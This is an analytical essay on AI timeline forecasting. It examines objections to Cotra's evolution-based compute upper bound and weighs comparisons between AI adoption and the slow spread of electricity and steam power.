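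Except for Hesse's condition, the criteria make the upper bound depend on the direction of the difference, and there is some evidence about that direction. In a network with a million parameters, changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network after each change would take about a million runs to find which way to move them all. Gradient descent finds all million directions with roughly as much computation as a few runs. This shows why gradient descent usually learns much more than natural selection from the same amount of computation on tasks where both methods work, although the comparison is inexact because natural selection tests many mutations at once across a population.

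For general intelligence, however, gradient descent alone might do worse than evolution, because it doesn't change a network's structure, and finding the right structure may be most of the difficulty. But developers can design new structures themselves, or use an evolutionary program to search for them, and then train each one with gradient descent. The upper bound requires only that some combination of these methods does at least as well as natural selection. To use the difference as an objection to the bound, a critic would have to explain what evolution could find that such a combination would miss.

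### Many differences and a hidden relevant one

Most of these criteria require knowing a good deal about what causes what, and nobody has a complete account of what produces intelligence. The number of differences therefore supports the bare objection better than any particular difference does. A critic can say that evolution and AI research differ in so many ways that at least one difference probably matters, even if nobody can yet say which.

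This is a respectable way to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, textbooks usually say that an analogy is weaker the more differences there are between the two things and the less people know about them. David Hume thought that any difference weakens the evidence proportionally. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. John Stuart Mill rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets' other properties.

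Rats and mice are alike in most respects, but someone who had tested aflatoxins only on mice could easily have concluded that the poison doesn't cause cancer in people. The relevant difference was one step in how the animals process it, and someone who didn't know about that step wouldn't have included it in a list of differences.

A simple model shows how the number of differences could matter. Suppose there are n differences whose effects nobody understands, and each has an independent probability p of changing the compute requirement by a large amount. The probability that at least one does so is

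1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 differences independently has a 5% chance of greatly changing the estimate, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A forecaster who offered a point estimate would have good reason to worry, since a large change in either direction would make it wrong.

An upper bound is less likely to fail. If only one in five of the large changes raises the requirement, p falls to 1% and the probability of at least one such change is about 18%. The probability that the bound fails is lower still, because the increase would also have to exceed the compute saved by gradient descent and human insight. But 18% isn't negligible, and Cotra assigned only a 10% probability to AI needing more compute than the evolution anchor. A critic who could defend numbers like these might reasonably argue that she should raise that probability.

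There's no good way to get the numbers. The encyclopedia entry describes a counting problem with arguments of this kind, since people can divide the same facts into as many or as few differences as they like. For example, evolution's lack of a designer, a plan and a goal could count as three differences or one. Splitting 20 differences into 40 while keeping p at 5% raises the 64% to 87% without adding any information. The differences also aren't independent, because many have the same cause.

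Lists of differences and similarities are also biased, because critics pick out the differences and defenders pick out the similarities. Rats differ from people in far more ways than they differ from mice, yet the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse was. Someone who went by the number of differences would have trusted the mouse's results to predict the rat's, and would have been wrong.

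An analogy can also hold when people don't know the mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. He suggested that lightning would also share a thirteenth, an attraction to metal points. He knew of no causal connection between this and the other twelve, but he turned out to be right. Unlike AI forecasters, he could propose an experiment to find out.

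The possibility of hidden differences is therefore a reason for a forecaster to be less certain, especially one who has left no room for unknown causes. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether Cotra's 10% should have been 20% or 40%. For that, a critic would need either a specific difference that could plausibly raise the requirement or a record of how often similar comparisons have failed.

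## Differences that could break the upper bound from evolution

A difference can break the upper bound only if it raises the compute needed for AI, relative to evolution, by more than the other differences lower it. Critics have found some candidates, and a few come from people who agree that rerunning evolution would probably produce intelligence but doubt that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

### The world that evolution had for free

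Cotra's figure covers only the computation done by nervous systems. Animals also needed things to see, eat and run away from, which the physical world supplied without anyone computing them. A developer who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate that world too. One critic of the anchor compared this to AlphaGo, whose developers had to keep track of the Go board as well as run the network.

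If the world takes r times as much computation as the nervous systems in it, the total is A × (1 + r), and the extra cost in orders of magnitude is

d = log10(1 + r)

Simulating the world adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude to the upper bound if it takes as much compute as simulating its inhabitants, but 6 if it takes a million times as much. The critic didn't commit to a value, and gave examples ranging from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet with a full atmosphere, which might be beyond any existing supercomputer.

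Another reader estimated how detailed a simulated world could be without adding much computation. The nervous systems in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, so simulating the world at 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second would hardly change the total. That is nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which the reader thought was probably enough for detailed physics. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own detailed surroundings, simulated at 10^11 FLOP per second (a modest graphics card), the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. The reader doubted that the worms mattered that much.

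The critic wasn't satisfied, partly because animals move between squares, so the computers would have to keep their pieces of the world consistent. That might make the simulation hard to split up, in which case it could take decades to run however many chips the developer bought. The reader answered that the anchor was a thought experiment about whether the computation would work. That's a fair defence of the bound on compute, but not of any date a forecaster derives from it.

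Cotra considered this problem in her report, where she wrote that all her anchors assume that running the model takes far more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true of text and images, which take almost no computation to supply. As she understood it, game-playing systems used roughly as much computation as the games they played, which would make r about 1. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but thought the model would probably still use more computation than the environment.

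The cost of the nervous systems is also uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, and imagined simulating them over a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. The total depends on how much detail each neuron needs:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
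| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The totals here come from multiplying their inputs. The lower end of their published range, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second for a computer that had to finish within a year, is about a thousand times smaller than those inputs imply. Cotra's 10^41 is close to the lowest of these totals, so anyone who thinks intelligence depends on the electrical details of neurons should put the bound many orders of magnitude higher. But artificial networks have succeeded at vision and language with units far simpler than any of these neurons, which is a good reason to think intelligence doesn't depend on those details.

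Shulman and Bostrom also considered that evolution didn't have to simulate its environment. They wrote that simulating one accurately down to the smallest physical details would take a hopeless amount of computation. Robots in the real world wouldn't solve this, because they would have to live at the speed of real animals and might need millions of years. But Shulman and Bostrom thought a copy of nature was unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. A developer could use abstract tests of reasoning, and could perhaps judge a creature's competence without simulating its whole life.

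The critic is right that 10^41 FLOP leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world, and a forecaster who wants a safe upper bound should raise it. Raising it to 10^48 would delay the date by fourteen years if feasible compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year. But this doesn't show that AI will need more than 10^41, because most of the savings over evolution apply to simulating the world as well as the brains. If gradient descent needs ten billion times fewer trials than natural selection, the developer also has to simulate the world for ten billion times fewer trials. The bound fails only if the simulated world has to be extremely detailed, and the progress of systems trained mostly on text is evidence against that.

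### Luck on the way to intelligence

Human intelligence may have been a fluke. If so, a developer who reran evolution once would probably get worms or clever birds and have to start again. Suppose that a rerun from the first neurons succeeds with probability q. The developer should expect to need 1/q attempts, so luck adds

d = −log10 q

If evolution had only a one-in-ten chance of producing human-level intelligence, the upper bound rises by one order of magnitude, and a one-in-a-million chance raises it by six. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case, Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. No reduction in compute that a developer could make elsewhere would offset a factor that large.

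People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so evolution's success on Earth, the only planet anyone has examined closely, does not by itself show that success was likely. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect and disagree about how to correct for it.

One proposal, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If it lands heads, ten people come into existence, each alone in a numbered room, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. You discover that your room is one of the first ten.

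With SSA alone, you should be almost sure of heads. Everyone would be in such a room after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. With SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

SIA strongly supports the bound. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as there are under Hard Intelligence, so someone who uses SIA can practically rule out Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Another strange result of SIA is that anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Even SIA doesn't make intelligence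 inevitable, since on Shulman and Bostrom's analysis it could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

With SSA, we learn nothing about the difficulty of evolving intelligence from the fact that we exist. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that other branches of life did, and some of them acquired a good deal of it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

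In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three interpretations of this. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve from such an ancestor. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, and we see it only because no other kind leads to observers. The third is more plausible than it sounds, because eyes evolved many times but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

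The dates give some further evidence. Suppose a planet has to get through n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that finish by time t is

(t / T)^n

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and had roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. If this required seven hard steps, about 22% of successful planets would finish that early, compared with fewer than one in 50,000 if it required fifty. Evolution therefore probably didn't go through dozens of hard steps. Under the same model, there was very likely at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

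But one hard step may be enough, because this method limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with Robin Hanson's example of people who have an hour to pick several locks. Among those who finish in time, a lock that usually takes a million years to pick took about as long as one that usually takes ten hours. The method also doesn't detect quick dead ends. If nearly every planet soon evolves a kind of nervous system that can't develop into intelligence, success is rare even though the successful planets have ordinary timings.

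The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Evolution took about as long to produce us as the Earth stays habitable, which would be a coincidence if intelligence usually appeared much faster. So he thought intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets last. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is mixed under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), perhaps with moderate support for the view that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

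Progress in AI is evidence without this selection effect, because people would still have been around to notice if neural networks had never learned to recognise a face or write a paragraph. Developers also train their systems on text and pictures made by people, so they may not have to repeat whatever luck was involved in the evolution of human intelligence.

The possibility that evolution got lucky is still the best reason not to treat the bound as certain. It is better treated as a small chance that the bound fails completely than as a multiplier on the compute estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a late step in evolution was extremely unlikely and that developers can't get around it should lower their probability that the bound holds by about 5%. Cotra's 10% probability that requirements exceed the evolution anchor is enough to cover this risk, but not much more.

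### Data and training environments

In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a user called greghb, who had worked on tests of language ability, told Karnofsky that developers had been lucky to have so much written text. Kokotajlo answered that a rich company could pay 2,000 professionals to collect data.

Kokotajlo pointed out that people become generally intelligent from ordinary life, with books and conversation, so a system doesn't need enormous amounts of special data. But greghb thought this missed the point, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain before birth, while transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, "don't know what to do with a lifetime of experience". Engineers might one day copy what the baby starts with, but that would be a new method, and Cotra's calculation was supposed to work with the methods of 2020.

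They also disagreed about whether text contains enough information. A model that predicts the next word in a physics textbook would do better if it understood physics, because it would then get the answers at the back right. But greghb doubted that there was enough such text to teach it physics, and didn't know how anyone would find out. Kokotajlo had cited research showing that models which predict text better also seem more human in conversation. That research rested on two small experiments, with 8 and 24 data points.

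Kokotajlo thought that data had to be obtainable for only one transformative task. greghb replied that the tasks may all need the same general ability, so a shortage of data for one would be a shortage for all. Kokotajlo also noted that Cotra had given a 10% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. He thought perhaps half of that was for a lack of data, and suggested that anyone who disagreed could put 25% in her spreadsheet.

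Karnofsky sided with greghb on most of these points. He asked why transformative events have been so rare if five or more separate tasks could each transform the world. He called the objection "one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors". He also thought it stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on, unless a reader was determined to turn "brains and AIs are different" into a specific argument about the most important difference.

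He kept his forecast anyway, because he expected developers to find new sources of data. They could record researchers at work, design products that collect data, or use the many digital records that science and engineering leave. He also thought the human environment was challenging mostly because of other people, so developers might create a good environment by making AI systems compete with each other, without reproducing details like how our ancestors found food. That would take a lot of compute, which the evolution anchor allows for.

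Later developments partly support Karnofsky's expectation. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and Abram, Tsvi argued that AI progress could stall near the human level because people produced most of the data. Abram agreed that this limits systems that only imitate text, but described how developers had raised the limit. They used human ratings to teach models to prefer better answers. Then, from 2024, they gave models problems whose answers a computer can check, and trained them on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. A supply of checkable problems is in effect a training environment, and each attempt produces new data. Abram also mentioned the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, which partly answers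 greghb's claim about a lifetime of experience.

By early 2026, there was no sign that limits on data had stopped compute from being useful. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits most of the improvement since 2020 to compute. It says AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are gradually becoming able to do those that take hours. METR, a group that tests AI agents, reported in May 2026 that its existing tasks didn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. This is a version of greghb's complaint that researchers can't tell how close they are.

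Developers have solved the part of the problem where answers are easiest to check, as in mathematics and programming. Answers are much harder to check for work like running a company. The need for suitable environments is a fairly weak objection to the bound on compute, since evolution shows that some environment is good enough and developers could spend an enormous budget looking for another. It is a more serious objection to estimated dates, because developers may have enough compute before they have the environments.

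### A method that stops improving

A method may also stop improving before it reaches the target. In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that GPT would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he compares GPT with support vector machines, an older technique. People could tell early on that these would never lead to AGI, because using more compute didn't keep producing better answers. He wrote that deep learning had no obvious limit of this kind "(yet)".

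AI systems did not level off. METR measures them by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimates rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours, more than 250 times as long, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026.

This is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the exact GPT architecture, trained with 2021 techniques and scaled up to about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Nobody has announced such a model. The systems of 2026 also learned through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and they use much more computation per answer because they reason at length before replying. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds a bend in the trend of task lengths around 2024, when systems began using this extra computation. So a pure GPT might have levelled off, and the new methods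 may be why progress continued.

There is a little evidence from before models were trained to reason at length. In his debate with Tsvi, Abram rated GPT-4's writing at roughly undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus's at graduate level. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, six months before the first models trained to reason at length. But education level is an imprecise scale, and both models had already been trained on human ratings.

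*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the new methods are not the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky expected, and that the trends researchers measure have mostly continued as before. Yudkowsky's standard was fairly high, since he would have counted even much better versions of "mixture of experts", which splits a network into specialised parts, as deep learning. But he also said that even a small change like that would spoil Cotra's calculation if it cut costs faster than she assumed.

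The upper bound doesn't depend much on which method produced the progress, since developers can change methods when one stops improving. Karnofsky's version of the assumption, that something not too far from GPT would be a strong contender, has done better than Yudkowsky's suspicion, but it hasn't been proved right, because the systems of 2026 could still level off before they transform the economy.

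Even if every method like GPT levelled off, a vast evolutionary search might still work. Tsvi thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them by testing whole designs by how well a mind developed from each one over a lifetime. Developers mostly test their models' answers. If he is right, much of their compute goes into improving a design that may be missing something, while part of evolution's went into finding the design. But developers with as much compute as evolution used could test designs this way too. Tsvi's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a long wait with current methods than to expect AI to need more than 10^41 FLOP.

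### Hardware, energy and money

The remaining objection is to the date, not the bound on compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even for something as absurd as simulating 500 million years of evolution.

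Nostalgebraist tested this by changing the hardware assumption. With no further hardware improvement, Cotra's model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. An improvement of about 900-fold raised this to 52%, and her full assumption gave 78%. Some readers thought these jumps looked arbitrary. A defender of the report replied that the forecast spreads its probability over about twenty orders of magnitude of compute, so each extra order of magnitude should add a few percentage points.

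By those figures, "wrapper" is an exaggeration. Hardware accounts for a bit more than half of the 78%, and bigger budgets and better algorithms supply the rest. But the objection is much stronger against the evolution anchor in particular. Suppose the largest economy is worth $200 trillion in 2100. With Cotra's limits of a millionfold improvement in price and 1% of GDP in spending, the biggest affordable run would be

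(10^17 FLOP per dollar) × 10^6 × (2 × 10^12 dollars) = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

The evolution anchor is 500,000 times as large, so better algorithms have to make up the difference. Without the millionfold improvement in price, they would have to make up a factor of 5 × 10^11.

Energy is an even tighter limit. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 2 × 10^27 joules, which is more than three million years of the world's energy use at the present rate of roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Hardware that reached the limit would still need all the world's energy for about seven years. Nobody is going to run evolution's full computation, so a date based on the anchor assumes that people will find a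 more efficient way to do the same job. They probably will, but algorithms that make neural networks more efficient don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate a world full of animals.

The rising cost of chip factories is another constraint. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the report the most useful on the subject but doubts that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. One reader of the post pointed out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output in about 2047 and all of it in about 2080, so they can't both last that long. But a more expensive factory can also make more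 or better chips, so these figures don't show when computation will stop getting cheaper.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies to Nostalgebraist that continued hardware growth is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. But a meteor strike is very unlikely, while exponential growth in chips and budgets is bound to end at some point. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, as companies spent more, bought cheaper computation and ran their training for longer. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and companies won't keep making training runs longer if that means waiting years for each model.

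Its better answer is that AGI seems on track to arrive before Moore's Law ends. If AGI requires far less than 10^41 FLOP, developers may reach that amount while compute is still growing fast, and the limits on that growth won't matter. The limits matter most to a forecaster who thinks AI will need nearly as much computation as evolution did, because the upper bound on compute could be correct without implying any date for AGI.

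## Comparisons with electricity and other earlier technologies

Critics of Bio Anchors point to differences between evolution and AI because they doubt its forecast. When AI is compared to an earlier technology, the objection usually comes from the other side. People who expect slow change point to electricity, which took decades to transform industry, and people who expect fast change object that AI is very different.

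In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to have profound effects, but over decades, because organisations, working habits and laws have to change first.

### Electric power in steam-age factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine ran all the machines through drive belts that turned at the same speed. History News Network explains that owners had to place machines to suit the engine rather than the order of the work. When electricity arrived, they replaced the steam engine with a dynamo and left the rest alone, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came later, when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory to suit the product.

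New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but steam engines still supplied around 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. The economist Paul David compared dynamos with computers, which also seemed slow to raise productivity. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A shorter version, David (1990), is the usual source for the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at about 40 years.

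Steam power was also slow to produce gains. An IMF article (2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise its growth much.

David warned that his comparison would have many limitations if taken very literally. One limitation is that the lag may be shrinking. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Lags of roughly 60, 40 and 25 years suggest that economies now adapt faster, but three cases with loosely chosen starting dates can't establish a trend.

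### Which date the comparison bounds

Let c be the year when AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy, and L the number of years from then until it does. Then

date of transformation = c + L

The history of electricity suggests a minimum for L, perhaps twenty or thirty years, but it gives no information about c. Narayanan and Kapoor are explicit about this in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

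Someone can accept this lower bound on L and still expect the capability soon. Cotra's forecast gives roughly c, but she defines a transformative system by its effect on economic growth, which comes at c + L. If c is 2050, her original median, and L is at least 25 years, the transformation comes no earlier than 2075. A reader who takes 2050 as the date of 30% growth is assuming that L is close to zero.

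The estimate also depends on when the forty years start. Electricity's forty years began with an early, limited form of the technology, and companies can likewise start reorganising around weak AI systems before c. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is 2062, whether the decisive capability arrives in 2030 or 2055. If it arrives in 2055, L would be only seven years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument about c. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Self-driving cars took two decades because each improvement depended on data from real roads. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. If this argument is right, the capability itself could arrive later, but the argument is based on how AI systems learn and doesn't need the comparison with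 electricity.

### The objection from people who expect fast change

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it disputes their evidence that adoption is slow. Kokotajlo and Alexander both belong to the group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had found about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answers that these users are unusually cautious and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

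Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this reply mostly failed to address their argument. In their guide, they distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which requires them to change how they work. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the tasks counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures are compatible because the surveys asked different questions, but the gap shows how much measured adoption depends on what counts as use.

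The point about aggressive adopters is stronger than the survey figures. A lower bound on time requires every route to transformative AI to be slow, whereas Cotra's upper bound requires only one workable route. Hospitals and courts may take thirty years to adopt AI, but that doesn't support a lower bound if another part of the economy can change in five. The aggressive adopters the AI Futures Project has in mind are AI companies, the government and the military.

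Fast adopters still have to become a large part of the economy, as the steam industries did, before they can raise overall growth much. Suppose AI-run businesses make up 1% of the economy and grow by 50% a year while the rest grows by 2%. After ten years they would make up about 32%, and the whole economy would be growing by about 17% a year. That is much faster than the economy grew with electricity, but the example assumes that customers keep buying at steady prices and that nothing outside these businesses, such as a shortage of power or land, holds them back.

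### AI that does the work of adoption

One claimed difference is that AI can help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the idea that advanced systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, so people had to. Much of electricity's lag came from that redesign, so the difference is relevant and suggests a shorter lag for AI.

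How much shorter depends on the share of the lag that AI can speed up. If that share is f and AI does the work s times as fast, then

L for AI = L for electricity × (1 − f + f/s)

With a starting lag of 40 years and s at 100, the lag falls to about 20 years if f is 50%, 8 years if f is 80% and 2.4 years if f is 95%. Raising s further hardly shortens the lag, since it can't drop below the part that AI doesn't speed up.

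The two sides therefore disagree mainly about f. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, in regulation and the difficulty of getting people to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to get around such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could happen, but no one has observed it.

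The AI Futures Project also says that AI needs little reorganisation, because a lawyer can consult it much as they would consult a paralegal. This differs less from electricity than it seems, because the dynamo also fitted easily into the old factory, and productivity barely improved at that stage.

But power was a small part of a factory's costs, while wages are a large part of most companies' costs. Suppose power made up 4% of a factory's costs and electricity halved that. The owner would save 2% of total costs, and would have to redesign the factory to gain more. If wages make up 60% of costs and AI takes over half the work for almost nothing, the owner saves 30% without redesigning anything. So electricity is a reasonable guide to AI that assists workers, but a much worse guide to AI that can replace them. The AI Futures Project conceded in 2025 that AI wasn't yet a full replacement even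 for junior professionals. Adopting AI also still took human work. OpenAI, for example, was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

### AI as software

Factories had to buy motors and wait for power lines, but most office workers already have everything they need to use a chatbot. A report by the AI company Anthropic (2025) gives this as one reason for AI's fast adoption, and notes that electricity took over 30 years to reach farms after it reached cities. This difference is also relevant, but it removes only the part of the lag caused by equipment. If equipment accounted for 15 of electricity's 40 years of lag, the other 25 years would remain.

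*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed workers in the first year after their companies began introducing Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The workers saved time on individual tasks, but their organisations didn't change the way they operated. That fits the history of the dynamo, although the study couldn't have found much organisational change, because these workers were often the only people on their teams with access.

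Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but one of their examples suggests that the effect can be larger. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI had removed an obstacle for all its users at once without asking them to learn anything, whereas an electricity company could not rearrange all its customers' factories overnight.

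Being software helps AI less with physical work. The AI Futures Project agrees that there are more barriers where companies need robots and refitted factories, but it thinks they can be overcome.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. It expects AI to start a loop in which better systems build better systems, and argues that slow diffusion would hardly affect this loop because AI companies are skilled users who face little regulation.

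By itself, this difference changes c but not L. If AI research speeds up and the decisive system arrives in 2030 instead of 2045, a thirty-year lag still puts the transformation in 2060. Self-improvement weakens the case for the lower bound on L only if the resulting systems are much better at the work of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they would be, again because a better technical design doesn't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

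AI could also speed up research in other fields. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many other inventions and the microscope because it improved research itself. The paper calls AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. If AI is more like the microscope, the dynamo is a poor guide to how much AI will eventually raise growth, but companies will still need time to adopt what researchers invent.

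L doesn't matter for some forecasts. As Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out, an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A forecast of when AI could help with a serious cyberattack therefore shouldn't include electricity's forty-year lag.

### What the adoption figures count

Both sides cite figures on how fast AI is spreading, but the figures measure different things.

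| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 100 million in about two months |
| US adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% |
| US employees who used AI at work, 2025 | 40%, up from 20% in 2023 |
| US work hours that involved generative AI, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Resulting gain in US labour productivity | 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points |

Anthropic reports the employee figure. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the original essay, quotes the essay's August 2024 figures and a comparison to personal computers, which had reached only 20% of adults after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for more hours than people use AI, so AI adoption could even be slower than PC adoption was.

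Devine's 78% is a share of the power that drove machines, not a share of the factories that owned a motor. The closest figure for AI is the share of work hours spent using it, which was very small in 2024. The productivity figures also depend on an estimate of how much AI helps. They imply that AI makes an hour's work about 25% more productive. A system that did the whole task would have a far larger effect.

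*The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that the share of firms using AI has grown by about 27% a year in the European Union. A shorter series from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives 52%. At those rates, the share doubles about every 2.9 and 1.6 years, respectively. Neither rate can last long, because the share can't exceed 100%. A firm can count as a user if it applies AI in a single function, which the paper distinguishes from building AI into regular processes or having AI agents carry out and coordinate work.

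The wider economy showed little sign of a transformation by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) had already found that AI's effects on productivity and employment were modest compared with those in experiments, probably because organisations adjust slowly.

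These figures fit the comparison with electricity, but they are weak evidence for a lag of decades. The AI Futures Project expects most of the change to come after AI has automated AI research, so both sides would predict a more or less ordinary economy in early 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post by oliviahelens, similarly argues that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. The rise in METR's task lengths since GPT-4 is good evidence that capability can run ahead of economic output for a few years, but it can't show whether the gap will last for thirty.

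### Differences on demand

In 2026 an anonymous writer complained that people who worry about AI can always escape an inconvenient precedent. *But AI is Different* is mainly about the risks of AI, but one of its examples is self-improvement. A sceptic says that physical limits, such as how fast companies can build data centres, will slow progress, and the reply is that a smarter system will find a way around them. The writer describes three moves:

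- **Reference-class escape** puts superintelligence outside every set of past cases.
- **Capability as universal solvent** assumes that enough intelligence removes any obstacle.
- **Disanalogy on demand** describes the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument needs.

The complaint is fair against anyone who says only that AI is different. It also applies to the claim that superintelligence will overcome bureaucratic delays, because no delay today would count as evidence against that claim. It works less well against the claim that AI needs no new equipment, because people can check that claim and it affects a known part of the lag.

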